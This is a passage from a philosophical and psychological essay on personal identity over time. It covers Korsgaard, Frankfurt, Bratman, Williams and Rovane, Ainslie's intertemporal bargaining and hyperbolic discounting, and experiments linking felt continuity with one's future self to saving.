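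### Korsgaard on having one body and one life

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who follows Immanuel Kant, thinks Parfit looks for the self in the wrong place. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experience as the person who will later have her body. She argues that she still has practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent:

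1. She has only one body to act with, so she must settle conflicts among her motives if she is to do anything.
2. When she deliberates, she has to think of the choice as hers, made on some principle, and can't merely wait to see which desire wins.
3. Most of what she chooses, such as a career or a friendship, takes years and needs the cooperation of whoever has her body later.
4. So she must identify with her future in order to be the agent she is now.

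Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains. One of these patients tried to hug his wife with one arm while his other arm shoved her away. Neither half can get anything done unless the two work together. Korsgaard thinks the need to act also unifies a person over time. In her view, someone is one continuing person because she has one life to lead, though we usually explain it the other way around.

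Parfit likes to compare persons to nations, but Korsgaard prefers to compare them to states. A nation is a people with a shared history, while a state exists only where citizens have adopted ways of settling disputes and planning together. She accepts that groups can also become agents in this way. With present technology, though, the human body is the basic unit of action, and the many functions that share a body urgently need to unite.

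On this account, the older Russian may have changed a great deal and still be the same agent, depending on how he changed. Korsgaard notes that philosophers' stories about lost identity often feature mad surgeons who rearrange someone's character from outside. If a person brings about the change herself, or it results from reactions for which she is responsible, she remains the author of her life. So the wife should ask how her husband lost his ideals. He may have read economics and argued with his friends until he concluded that the peasants would be worse off, or ten years of comfortable living may have worn the ideals away without his noticing. Korsgaard admits that it is often hard to tell whether a person changed herself or something changed her, and gives tragedy and trauma as examples.

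Korsgaard discusses the nobleman in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she argues that an agent must be unified to act at all. Garnett (2011) reviews the argument closely in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*. On Korsgaard's view, to act is to make yourself the cause of some end, which requires a principle of choice. Without one, you are a "mere heap" of impulses, and one of those impulses, rather than you, causes whatever your body does. Similarly, Canada's foreign minister can make demands of Iran on the country's behalf, as a Canadian pundit cannot, because Canada's constitution assigns her that role. To stay one agent over time, you also have to give some weight now to the reasons of your past and future selves.

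The young Russian expects to have different values one day, and he treats the reasons he will have then as obstacles. Korsgaard concludes that he is at war with himself and fails as an agent. On this reading, his wife has sided with his younger self against his older one.

Garnett doubts that the war shows what Korsgaard thinks it shows. Even a supremely virtuous person might have good evidence that she will suffer some moral catastrophe, and a duty to limit the damage beforehand. Korsgaard replies that such a person would regard the change as a decline in her rationality, whereas the nobleman merely expects to have other values. Garnett therefore changes the story so that the young man believes, in an old-fashioned feudal way, that every nobleman ought to give his inheritance to his own serfs. That reason applies only to noblemen, so it is not the kind of shared reason that Korsgaard thinks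 unity needs. But it still commits him to judging that his older self, who will also be a nobleman, acts irrationally by keeping the land.

The young man could have taken the gentler option of writing his older self a letter. In *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), a commentary on Stephen Darwall, Korsgaard describes a self-conscious mind as having authority over itself and being accountable to itself. Darwall argues that when you address a demand to someone as a reason, you treat him as able to accept it freely, without fear of what you will do if he refuses. The young man would have treated his older self this way by writing a letter, but by signing the deed he treats him as a hazard. Still, the older man could ignore a letter and keep the land, so the peasants would presumably prefer the deed.

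Korsgaard's account lets an agent have many projects without ranking them, so long as she has some way of choosing among them, and taking turns could be one. But meeting this condition doesn't ensure that she gets anything done. Korsgaard illustrates disunity with Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam, goes out for air and spots a book in a shop window. On the way in he meets his friend Neil and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache, and he goes home without having studied, bought the book or drunk his beer. Korsgaard thinks he fails because he always acts on his latest desire. Garnett retells the story with better motives. Jeremy has long wanted the book as a present for his father, and he is in love with Neil. He reflects carefully at each step about three projects he cares about, and the evening still goes just as badly.

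### Why be an agent at all?

David Enoch objects to any attempt to derive what we ought to do from what agency requires. He imagines a *shmagent*, a creature that lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. Even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without trying to unify herself, a shmagent can accept her argument and ask why it should care. The rules of chess apply to you if you are playing chess, but they don't give you a reason to play chess instead of a very similar game. Likewise, Enoch says, we would need a reason to be agents before the rules of agency had authority over us.

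Korsgaard answers that nobody can choose whether to be an agent. Deciding not to act is itself an action, so anyone who asks the question is already an agent. Other philosophers have tried to answer the objection in different ways. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency can give agents real reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have overrated the objection because they misunderstand where the norms of agency get their authority.

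The objection has little force against Marta. She already wants a copper vat and a finished history, and she must stay unified for years to get either, so she doesn't need agency to give her a reason. The older Russian can make better use of the objection, because he can run his estate, keep his word to his neighbours and plan next year's harvest without being unified with the socialist he used to be. If someone tells him that he is less unified than he might be, he can fairly ask what he would gain by giving up the land.

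### Frankfurt on caring

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, explains a lasting self by what a person cares about. In one of his examples, a mother concludes that the reasons favour giving her child up for adoption, but she can't bring herself to sign the papers, even though she hasn't reconsidered those reasons. Frankfurt thinks her refusal deeply expresses her will. Garnett cites the example against Korsgaard, since the mother seems to act as an agent without following any general principle. She wants to keep this child, and need not have any view about what other mothers should do.

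Frankfurt's argument about time begins with the difference between wanting and caring. A desire can come and go in a minute, but caring about something means guiding yourself by it for a while and minding whether you continue to care. Anyone who does this must think of herself as having a future. So people who care about things themselves connect the moments of their lives, whereas a creature with only desires would have one desire after another.

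Frankfurt's account describes the young Russian very well. He cares about the peasants, and he also cares about continuing to care, which is why he goes to a lawyer. But if he has stopped caring by middle age, then on this account no part of the older man's will still favors the peasants. His wife has to act on what she herself cares about. She might also look for signs that he is still divided, such as being unable to meet her eye when he asks.

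Frankfurt's term for not being divided in this way is *wholeheartedness*. A wholehearted person can still have conflicting desires. A man may want to go to a concert and to see a film on the same evening. If the concert sells out, he goes to the film, because both desires are fully his and he only has to decide which comes first. Another man wants to congratulate an acquaintance but also feels a spiteful wish to hurt him. If he misses the chance to congratulate him, he doesn't hurt him as the next best thing, because he has rejected the spite rather than ranked it below his other desires. So a person can be wholehearted about many projects and not rank them until two compete for the same time.

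Frankfurt still has to explain why the rejecting attitude is more truly the person's own than the spite. If a further attitude has to approve it, that one needs approval too, without end. Frankfurt's later answer is that the regress stops when the person is satisfied, meaning that he has no active interest in changing his state of mind. J. David Velleman questions the ideal of wholeheartedness itself. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, and argues that the patient's trouble came from his efforts to disown the hatred. A defender of Frankfurt can reply that the Rat Man needed to admit the hatred without siding with it, which is compatible with being wholehearted. Still, people trying to do this may find it hard to know whether they have resolved a conflict or repressed it.

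### Bratman's plans

Michael Bratman, who works on intention, thinks ordinary plans provide much of what ties a life together. People have little time to think, and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so they settle some things early. In June, Marta decides to visit the provincial archive on the second weekend of October. The plan is partial, since she hasn't looked at trains, but it already means that she has to work out how to get there and that she can't go to a cheese fair the same weekend. According to Bratman, her plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she should work out the means in time and not reopen the plans without cause.

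Some plans concern how to deliberate. Marta might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish to be admired when she divides up her Saturdays. Bratman calls this a *self-governing policy* and argues that it can represent where she stands in a way that a passing desire can't. An attitude that represents a lasting person should help make her one person over time, and self-governing policies do this by connecting her earlier decisions to her later conduct, with ties much like those Parfit counts. So when such a policy guides Marta, and she is satisfied with it in Frankfurt's sense, she is governing herself.

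Bratman's theory is unusually well suited to projects that nobody has ranked. He takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who could join the Free French or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Neither claim outweighs the other, and they aren't equal either. If the student decides to stay, the case for leaving is still as strong as it was before, but if he reopened the question every day he would do neither thing well. His decision organizes his life in a way that his values alone didn't determine.

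Bratman denies that planning to do something pointless gives you a reason to do it, so the older Russian may reconsider his younger self's plan if he now thinks the gift a mistake. Bratman adds that it matters how a person will see things afterwards. Someone who plans to have one glass of wine, and wants a second when the time comes, will usually be glad the next day that she stuck to the plan. But the landowner won't be glad that he lost his land, and he may never thank his wife, because his values have changed permanently.

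*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), a reply to Korsgaard among others, also argues that when you commit yourself to an act, you aim at unity with a perspective later than the act, and needn't share any principle with the self who acts. Ulysses fits this account, since he wants to agree with the self who gets home and doesn't mind disagreeing with the self tied to the mast. The nobleman may have no such later self to agree with. If he returned to socialism on his deathbed, his wife would turn out to have served him well, but she can't know whether he will when she has to answer him.

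### Ground projects, and whether a life needs a story

The British philosopher Bernard Williams asks why anyone should want a future. Some desires depend on being alive. If you are going to be alive next winter, you want to be warm, but that desire gives you little reason to stay alive. Other desires, which he calls *categorical*, don't depend on this. A woman who wants to finish writing a history of a canal has a reason to stay alive until it is done. Williams calls projects that give people such reasons *ground projects*. If these projects are what give a person reason to go on, someone who lost all of hers would have no clear reason to care about a later life, even if the person living it remembered her current one.

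Williams illustrates the point with Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at forty-two for three hundred years. She has run out of things to care about, so she refuses another dose and dies. The story isn't evidence about what would happen to most people, since Čapek could have written about a woman who found new interests.

A person can have many ground projects and needn't rank them. Williams thinks they usually form a web, so that losing one leaves her with plenty to live for. Korsgaard concludes from his work that we can't say we take up long projects because we expect to live long, since the projects are what give us reasons for surviving.

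Williams argued elsewhere that a person's identity depends on the body, so on his view the older Russian is the same man as the young socialist, with different reasons to live. This explains the young man's despair rather well, since he expects to live later for nothing he now values. But the older man's projects give him reasons in just the same way. The wife may also have a ground project of her own. Parfit doesn't say whether she is a socialist too, but if she is, she could refuse her husband because she wants the peasants to have the land, whatever she once promised.

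Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), held that the unity of a person's life requires more than projects, and that it is the unity of a story in which she is on a quest for what is good and can answer for what she has done. Charles Taylor has defended a similar view. Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004) rejects both the claim that people experience their lives as stories and the claim that a good life requires it. Strawson calls some people, including himself, *Episodic*. They know that they are human beings with a past, but they don't feel that the self they are now was there in the remote past or will be there in the distant future. He sees no sign that such people are worse friends or less responsible, and he suspects that telling yourself the story of your life often gets in the way of understanding it.

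MacIntyre's allies can reply that Strawson's idea of narrative is too literary. Anyone keeping a promise or finishing a book knows that she is partway through something, and perhaps that is narrative enough. Strawson anticipated this reply, and says that if making coffee counts as a narrative because you have to do things in the right order, then the thesis is trivial. He seems right. His evidence that happy Episodics exist is mainly his own experience and his reading of writers such as Montaigne, but a single good life without a story is enough to refute the claim that every good life needs one.

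A story of the nobleman's life wouldn't settle his quarrel with his wife, because each of them can tell one that fits every event in it. She can describe a generous man who was corrupted, while he can describe a naive man who learned better.

### Rovane and several agents in one body

Carol Rovane comes closest to agreeing with the young man that he and the landowner are two. John Locke thought that a person was not the same thing as a human animal, and that consciousness made the difference. In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) Rovane keeps the distinction, but what makes a person, on her account, is a commitment to a unifying project. As Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency* explains, it follows that one human being can be home to several persons, and that several human beings can make up one. Her argument runs roughly like this:

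1. An agent is a single point of view from which someone deliberates, and which she is committed to making rationally coherent.
2. Nature doesn't fix how much such a point of view takes in. Rovane (2014) calls rational unity "always a product of effort and will".
3. People make that effort for the sake of projects that they couldn't carry out otherwise.
4. So an agent extends as far as the project and the commitment do, which may be part of a life, a whole life or a group.

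On this view, Marta's three savings jars don't make her three agents. They would be a sign of separate agents if her cheesemaking and her canal history each had its own deliberations, and neither took account of what the other had decided. As long as she sits down on Saturday morning and considers both, there is one point of view. The Russian landowner is a new agent if he has stopped including the young man's commitments in his deliberations. But the young man made his plan with his wife. The two of them may have formed a small group agent whose project was to give away the land, and if she is still committed to it, part of that agent remains and can refuse the landowner's request to revoke the plan.

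Korsgaard's point about the body counts against Rovane's view. Two agents in one body share a pair of hands and a bank account, and neither can be arrested without the other. Rovane can reply that people who share a house also have to coordinate, and may do so well or badly, but sharing a house doesn't make them one person. Another difficulty is that if effort creates the agent, it is unclear who makes the effort at the start. Korsgaard faces it too, since her agents constitute themselves by acting. The usual answer is that the effort mostly maintains unity rather than creating it. A person begins as a child with a rough unity that she didn't choose, and spends the rest of her life repairing and extending it.

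Rovane also asks more of an agent than Bratman or Williams does. For her, rational coherence includes ranking preferences and judging what is best, all things considered. Marta can have many projects, but if she permanently declined to rank the cheese against the canal, she would fall short of being a single agent by this standard. Many people decline to rank the things they love most, and they seem to manage their lives. If each of those loves were a small agent, these agents would have to bargain over how the person spends Saturdays.

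## George Ainslie's bargain between present and future choices

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, thinks this kind of bargaining happens within everyone, though mainly between what a person wants now and what she will want later. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he describes a person as a population of interests that win at different times. An *interest* is the set of mental habits she has learned because they bring her a particular reward. At breakfast Marta plans to spend the evening on the canal history, but at nine that night she turns on the television. On Ainslie's view, one interest won in the morning and another at night.

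Many psychologists describe the mind as having an executive in charge. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso compare this to the Elizabethan idea that the brain was a monarch who ordered the muscles about and kept down a rebellious stomach. They think a person is more like a modern state, whose leaders stay in power by brokering deals among people who want different things.

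The interests do have a common measure, which is reward. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that some choices would be impossible without one, and they cite evidence that the same midbrain circuits respond to cocaine, to winning a dollar and to an attractive face. The first argument is a little hasty, since Marta could alternate between two things she can't compare. But even if they are right about the common measure, she needn't be a fixed-utility agent, because a reward's value to her depends on when she is choosing.

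### Why preferences reverse

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists usually assume that it loses the same fraction of its remaining value in every unit of time, which gives an *exponential* curve. Ainslie thinks the curve is *hyperbolic*:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the reward's value now, A is its value without any delay, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value in the first day of delay, a third of the remainder in the second, and a quarter of the remainder in the third. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens.

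Suppose a customer offers Marta 50 euros for a young cheese today, or 100 euros if she lets it ripen for two more days. With k at 1 per day, the 100 euros are worth 100/3, or 33.3, to her now, so she takes the 50. If he had made the offer ten days in advance, the 50 would have been worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the 100 would have been worth 100/13, or 7.7, so she would have chosen to wait. Her preference flips when the smaller payment is one day away, though the offer is the same.

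An exponential discounter can be just as impatient, but she doesn't change her mind as time passes. If each day of delay leaves 60 per cent of a reward's value, 100 euros in two days are worth 36 to her now, so she also takes the 50. Ten days earlier, both values were smaller by the same factor, so she preferred the 50 then as well.

Real people often reverse their preferences. Ainslie and Monterosso cite an experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which more than 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delay to both grew. Such reversals leave a person open to a money pump. Ten days ahead, Marta would pay a euro to exchange the 50 for the 100, and on the day she would pay another euro to change back.

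One remedy is to take the choice away from her later self, as the Russian nobleman tried to do with his deed. In one of Ainslie's experiments, some pigeons that always took a small, immediate portion of food over a larger, delayed one would sometimes peck a key beforehand that removed the small portion from the later choice. People do something similar when they buy only healthy food or tell their friends that they have given up meat. Ainslie and Monterosso say that such devices mostly remove the need for willpower, so the devices don't explain how someone resists a temptation that is still in front of her.

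### Adding up a series of choices

Their explanation starts from the flat tail of the hyperbolic curve. Suppose the customer makes the same offer every five days, and Marta has to decide today what she will do on all his visits. She adds up the present values of the payments.

| Visits decided together | Present value of taking 50 each time | Present value of waiting for 100 each time |
|---|---|---|
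| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| 9 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 75.6 | 77.1 |

Waiting on the first visit loses her 16.7 in today's value, but waiting on the other nine gains her 18.1, because both payments on those visits are still some way off. If she decides all ten visits together, she waits. Deciding them together wouldn't make the exponential discounter wait. She keeps 60 per cent of a payment's value for each day of delay, so she values the 50 above the 100 by the same proportion on every visit.

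### Today's choice as a precedent

In life, though, the customer comes one day at a time, and nobody makes Marta decide about ten visits at once. Ainslie says she links them herself, by using what she does today to predict what she will do later. Someone on a diet knows that one snack will hardly affect her weight. But she also knows that her plans have failed before, and that the best sign of what she will do with tomorrow's snack is what she does with this one. If she eats it, she will expect to eat the others too, and will lose her hope of being slim. She has a *personal rule* once she treats each choice as a test case for all choices of that kind.

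Marta's savings for the copper vat show what such a rule can do. Say she puts 20 euros in the jar every Saturday for four years. Every Saturday she would rather spend the money on something else, such as dinner in town or a book about locks. Taking out 20 euros would delay the vat by a week, four years from now, which is too small a loss to outweigh a dinner tonight. If she simply followed her strongest interest each Saturday, the jar would be empty. Under the rule, however, taking the 20 euros is a sign that she will take them next week too, and that there will be no vat. Her interest in the vat may never be the strongest on any single Saturday, but she has it every Saturday, and the rule combines its strength across all of them.

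Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all of them do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Gold (2013) applies this to smoking in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*. A smoker who goes without a cigarette today bears the whole burden of doing so now, while much of the benefit goes to her decades later. She would most like to smoke today and give up tomorrow, but tomorrow she will want to put it off for another day. In an ordinary repeated game, players can punish someone who defects. Later selves can't punish earlier ones, but if she smokes today, her later selves have less reason to abstain, and that prospect works as a threat.

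Gold also explains why standard game theory predicts that the cooperation will fail. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the second has no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in. The first foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The same reasoning applies to Marta's ten visits. After two visits only eight are left, and with eight left she prefers the 50. If she can foresee giving in on the third visit, holding out on the first two sets no precedent. Ainslie's bargain therefore works best where there is no known last occasion. That is true of most eating, drinking and smoking, but less true of saving for a vat with a fixed price.

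In Gold's own solution, the self of the moment can ask what she, the person over time, should do, instead of "What should I do now?", and then play her part in the answer, as a member of a team does. This gives the lasting person a role in the reasoning, whereas for Ainslie no such person exists before the bargaining starts. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, treats the ego itself as something that emerges from the internal marketplace. Ainslie's account assumes less, but Gold's fits better with how people talk when they keep a resolution. Gold's account does not explain why someone who badly wants a cigarette would ask the team's question at all.

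### The bundling experiments

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) tested the idea with college students, using money in one experiment and food in another. The students chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Some made the choice five times, a week apart. Others chose once, in the first week, for all five weeks, and they took the larger rewards more often, as the sums predict. A third group chose week by week, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would probably predict the rest. Ainslie and Monterosso report that this suggestion also made people more patient, though less so than choosing once for all five weeks. Stein and Madden (2021) report in *Choice bundling, unpacked* that the suggestion's effect was statistically significant for food but not for money.

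When one choice settled all five weeks, the experimenter had done the bundling, so the result shows only that people add up delayed rewards roughly as Ainslie says. The group that heard the suggestion could still choose freely each week. Their results were weaker, but they are more direct evidence on whether a person can bind herself by treating a choice as a precedent.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested the binding version with eight rats. One lever delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and the other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced a single reward. In the other half, it produced the chosen delay and reward three times in a row. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes, and the difference was clearest when the immediate amount was between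 50 and 100 microlitres. The effect appeared in both the first and second halves of the experiment, but was stronger in the first. This result is good evidence that adding up a series of rewards doesn't depend on human culture, but it gives no reason to think that a rat regards a lever press as a precedent.

*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019), a systematic review, found four bundling experiments, three of which had worked. In one of the three, Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues repeated the students' design with smokers and found that merely suggesting bundling made them significantly more patient about money.

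These early studies had a flaw. A bundle of five rewards is worth more in total than one reward, and people are known to be more patient about larger sums. So Stein and Madden kept the totals at 500 dollars sooner or 1,000 dollars later, and paid them out in one, three or nine instalments. They asked 252 people online how long they would wait for the larger total. With a single payment, the average person would wait about 266 days. That corresponds to a k of roughly 0.004 per day, which is far more patient than Marta was about her cheese. With three instalments, the average person would wait about 443 days for the first one, and with nine, about 715. These averages were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts from each person's first answer. But individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to show that the formula was accurate to within a small margin.

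That study used imaginary money, as did *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which tested 302 smokers. Bundling led the smokers to give more weight to delayed gains, and it increased the weight they gave to delayed losses even more. Nobody in the study had to give up a cigarette, but a smoker might therefore do better to think about the years of illness her habit is adding up to than the years of health she would gain by stopping.

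All this assumes that people expect their later choices to match today's. Someone who considers a week of breakfasts may take the pastry today because she can have porridge tomorrow. Thinking about the whole week would then weaken her resolve, and Ainslie's rule would help only once she stopped believing her promises to eat porridge tomorrow.

### Bratman's objection

Michael Bratman accepts that today's choice may predict later ones but denies that this gives anyone a reason to resist temptation. Palma (2000), reviewing Bratman's book *Faces of Intention*, explains the objection with a pianist who is tempted to drink wine at dinner before a concert. If she abstains tonight, that may be evidence that she is the kind of person who abstains. But she either is that kind of person or she isn't, and abstaining to get that evidence won't make her one. Bratman says Ainslie has to show that her choice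 tonight is also a cause of her later choices.

Bratman compares Ainslie's reasoning to one answer to Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One holds some gold. The other holds a thousand times as much if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. People who take only the second box do so because that choice is a sign that the fortune is in it. Bratman thinks this is a mistake, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

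Ainslie replies that tonight's choice really does affect later ones, because the pianist will remember it. Tomorrow she will use what she did tonight to judge whether abstaining is worth the trouble. If she abstained, she will have a good prospect to protect, and so a motive to abstain again that she would otherwise lack. Ainslie and Monterosso call this process recursive. The more clearly a person sees her choice as a test case, the more it will influence her later choices, so her belief that it is a precedent helps to make it one. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where nothing you do can change what is in the box, because the pianist's later choices haven't happened yet and can still be influenced.

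This answers the objection as Bratman stated it, but the effect of today's choice on later ones must also be large enough. With ten visits from Marta's customer, she loses 16.7 today by holding out and can gain at most 18.1 later. Holding out is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of holding out on each later visit by about 92 percentage points, which seems like a lot to expect from one choice. Over a hundred visits, the possible gain is about 40.7, and an increase of 41 points is enough. Precedents can motivate someone to hold out when a rule covers a long stretch of life and the person believes that each choice strongly affects later ones.

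Ainslie and Monterosso also imagine a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she is destined to smoke a pack a day, there seems no point in refusing a cigarette now. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining seems worth the effort only while her future is in doubt. They conclude that abstaining matters as a precedent. But the angel's prediction also rules out the possibility that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving. The story shows that the smoker cares how today's choice is connected to later ones, but an ordinary habit would connect them just as well.

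In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) offers his own argument for keeping a rule, based on stable plans and anticipated regret. On this view, the pianist doesn't need to believe that one glass of wine will lead to others.

### What rules cost

Ainslie doesn't think more willpower is always better. *Breakdown of Will* describes several ways personal rules make people worse off. Most of them arise because every choice counts as a test, which is also what makes the rules work.

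A rule needs a boundary that is hard to argue with. "Never drink" is easier to keep than "drink moderately", because a person can persuade herself that one more glass is moderate. But a clear boundary may be badly placed. If Marta's rule is that nothing ever leaves the vat jar, she may wear leaking boots all winter, even though she knows that boots are a better use of 60 euros. She keeps the rule because she is afraid of what she would learn about herself if she made an exception. People can become misers this way, or work through every holiday, and others may think they have great self-control.

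Rules also make lapses more damaging. Suppose Marta believes that holding out today raises her chances on each of the next 99 visits by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth about 20 to her, more than the 16.7 she gives up by holding out. After she gives in once, she believes that holding out would raise her chances by only 25 points. That is worth about 10, so she gives in again, and her forecast gets worse. In Salamon's model a failed plan uses up the planner's credit, but in Ainslie's, one cheese sold too early can make the whole rule collapse. To save what is left, a person may declare the lapse a special case, or decide that a whole area of life lies outside her willpower. Ainslie compares such areas to the districts where city authorities used to tolerate vice to keep order elsewhere. A person also has a motive not to notice her lapses, since an unnoticed lapse sets no precedent.

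In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) distinguishes this kind of willpower, which he calls resolve, from suppression, in which a person pushes down an impulse or keeps her attention off it. Resolve may take little effort once a rule is secure. The ego-depletion experiments gave people dull tasks that called for something more like suppression, so their results are weak evidence against Ainslie's theory.

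### Is the curve really hyperbolic?

Ainslie and Monterosso acknowledged that people planning their finances often don't seem to discount hyperbolically. Later experiments have extended this exception to other choices about money. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had participants divide tedious tasks between an earlier and a later date. When the earlier date arrived, participants could revise the division, and they put off more of the work than they had planned to. When they divided money instead, their choices changed much less.

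A more recent doubt concerns what the curve measures. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value sums that would be paid immediately, but only after being shrunk repeatedly by a fixed percentage, as in exponential discounting. The participants' answers showed the same hyperbolic pattern as answers about real delays, so part of the pattern may come from people finding the arithmetic hard and giving rough answers. This is a problem for the online bundling studies, which asked for quick decisions about long series of imaginary payments. It is less of a problem for the work with pigeons and rats, because the animals waited a few seconds for real food.

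Ainslie's bargain can work even if he is somewhat wrong about the curve's shape, because it mainly requires that people overvalue whatever is close at hand. Many economists use a simpler rule, which David Laibson made popular in the 1990s. Rewards available now count in full, and all later ones are marked down by an extra fixed proportion. Suppose Marta counts every delayed euro as 40 cents, however long the delay. If she decides about a single visit, she takes the 50, because 100 euros in two days are worth only 40 to her. If she decides about two visits together, taking the smaller sum is worth 50 + 20 = 70 and waiting is worth 40 + 40 = 80, so two visits are enough to make her wait.

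## Experiments on saving for a future self and on conflicting projects

Ainslie attributes Marta's trouble with saving to how steeply a reward loses value with delay. Other psychologists think it also depends on who she expects to receive the money. If the woman who will own the copper vat in four years seems like somebody else, putting 20 euros in the jar is a gift to that other woman. Parfit described a boy who starts to smoke, knowing that he may suffer for it fifty years later. The boy hardly cares because he doesn't identify with his future self. Psychologists have turned this idea into a testable prediction that people who feel closer to their future selves will save more.

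### Felt closeness and savings

In *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow* (2009), Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues measured this closeness with seven pairs of circles, ranging from no overlap to almost complete overlap. Participants picked the pair that best showed how similar they felt to the person they would be in ten years.

Sixty-five Stanford undergraduates did this and came back at least a week later to make 21 hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one in 10 to 75 days. Those who had felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The students' ratings of how much they liked and cared about their future selves did not significantly predict their choices. This is surprising if saving is a kind of generosity towards a later person, but 65 students are too few to rule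 out a modest link.

A second group of 40 people chose between sums knowing that they would receive 18 per cent of one choice in cash. The correlation was 0.30, which for a group this size is significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. These participants also judged whether each of 96 adjectives described them now and, separately, whether it would in ten years. People who had picked closely overlapping circles gave matching answers more often, so the circles seem to reflect something about how people see themselves.

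The third group was 155 adults from the San Francisco area, aged 20 to 86, who reported what they owned. Those who felt more similar to their future selves had more assets. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.23 when the researchers allowed for age, so similarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in assets that remained. Felt similarity had no significant link with debt. The assets included people's homes, which can gain value without any saving. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues also point out that having more assets could make people feel more similar to their future selves, since someone who expects to be comfortable in ten years may be glad to identify with that person. An earlier study by Shane Frederick, which used a rating from 1 to 100 instead of circles, had found no significant link between closeness and patience.

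A much larger survey has since found the link with savings again. In late 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau questioned a nationally representative sample of 6,394 adults. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected to be the same person in five years, and placed their savings in one of seven bands, from nothing to 75,000 dollars or more. People who answered 50 points higher had savings 0.8 of a band higher on average. Among people of similar age, income, education and financial habits, the difference shrank to 0.2 of a band. That comparison may be too strict, because one of the habits was putting money into savings, and feeling close to one's future self might increase savings by encouraging that habit.

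In the same survey, closeness was not significantly related to how much people planned their finances. This counts against the idea that a single sense of being one person lies behind both saving and planning. But it fits the Russian nobleman, who planned very carefully for a man he didn't expect to resemble.

The most common answer in the survey was 100. A fixed-utility agent would presumably give the same answer about its values, since they never change. But Marta could also give it if she expected to go on caring about cheese, neighbours and canals without any fixed trade-off among them. A fixed-utility agent also wouldn't have to save, because its utility function might depend only on what it consumes this year.

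### Changing how close people feel

To test whether feeling close to one's future self affects patience, researchers have to change how close people feel. Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, manipulated how stable people believed identity to be. In one version, some students read that a person's core identity is what changes most after graduation, while others read that it stays much the same. People with a lower sense of continuity, whether manipulated or self-reported, more often accepted smaller, sooner rewards. They were also less willing to wait to save money on a purchase, and they wanted a larger premium for receiving a gift card later.

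This is better evidence about causes than a correlation with wealth. But the passage may have changed more than how close the students felt to their future selves, because a student who expects her tastes to change may doubt that she will still want what the gift card buys. The manipulation also shows that felt continuity is quite different from identity, since a few sentences altered how connected the students felt to their later selves but can't have altered how much their characters would really change by the following year.

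In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues put 50 people, mostly around 20 years old, in front of a virtual mirror in virtual reality. Half saw a digital version of their present face, and half saw the same face aged to about 70. Everyone then imagined receiving 1,000 dollars and divided it among a present for someone special, an extravagant occasion, a bank account and a retirement fund. Those who had seen their older face put an average of 172 dollars into the retirement fund, compared with 80 dollars for the others. The difference was significant on a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided one.

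A second experiment, with only 21 people, tested whether any old face might make people think about retirement. Participants saw either their own aged face or a stranger's. To hide the connection, the experimenter then pretended that the session had ended early and offered some supposedly unrelated surveys to fill the hour. Those who had seen their own aged face were more patient across three tasks, one of which paid out part of a real choice. This result also fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

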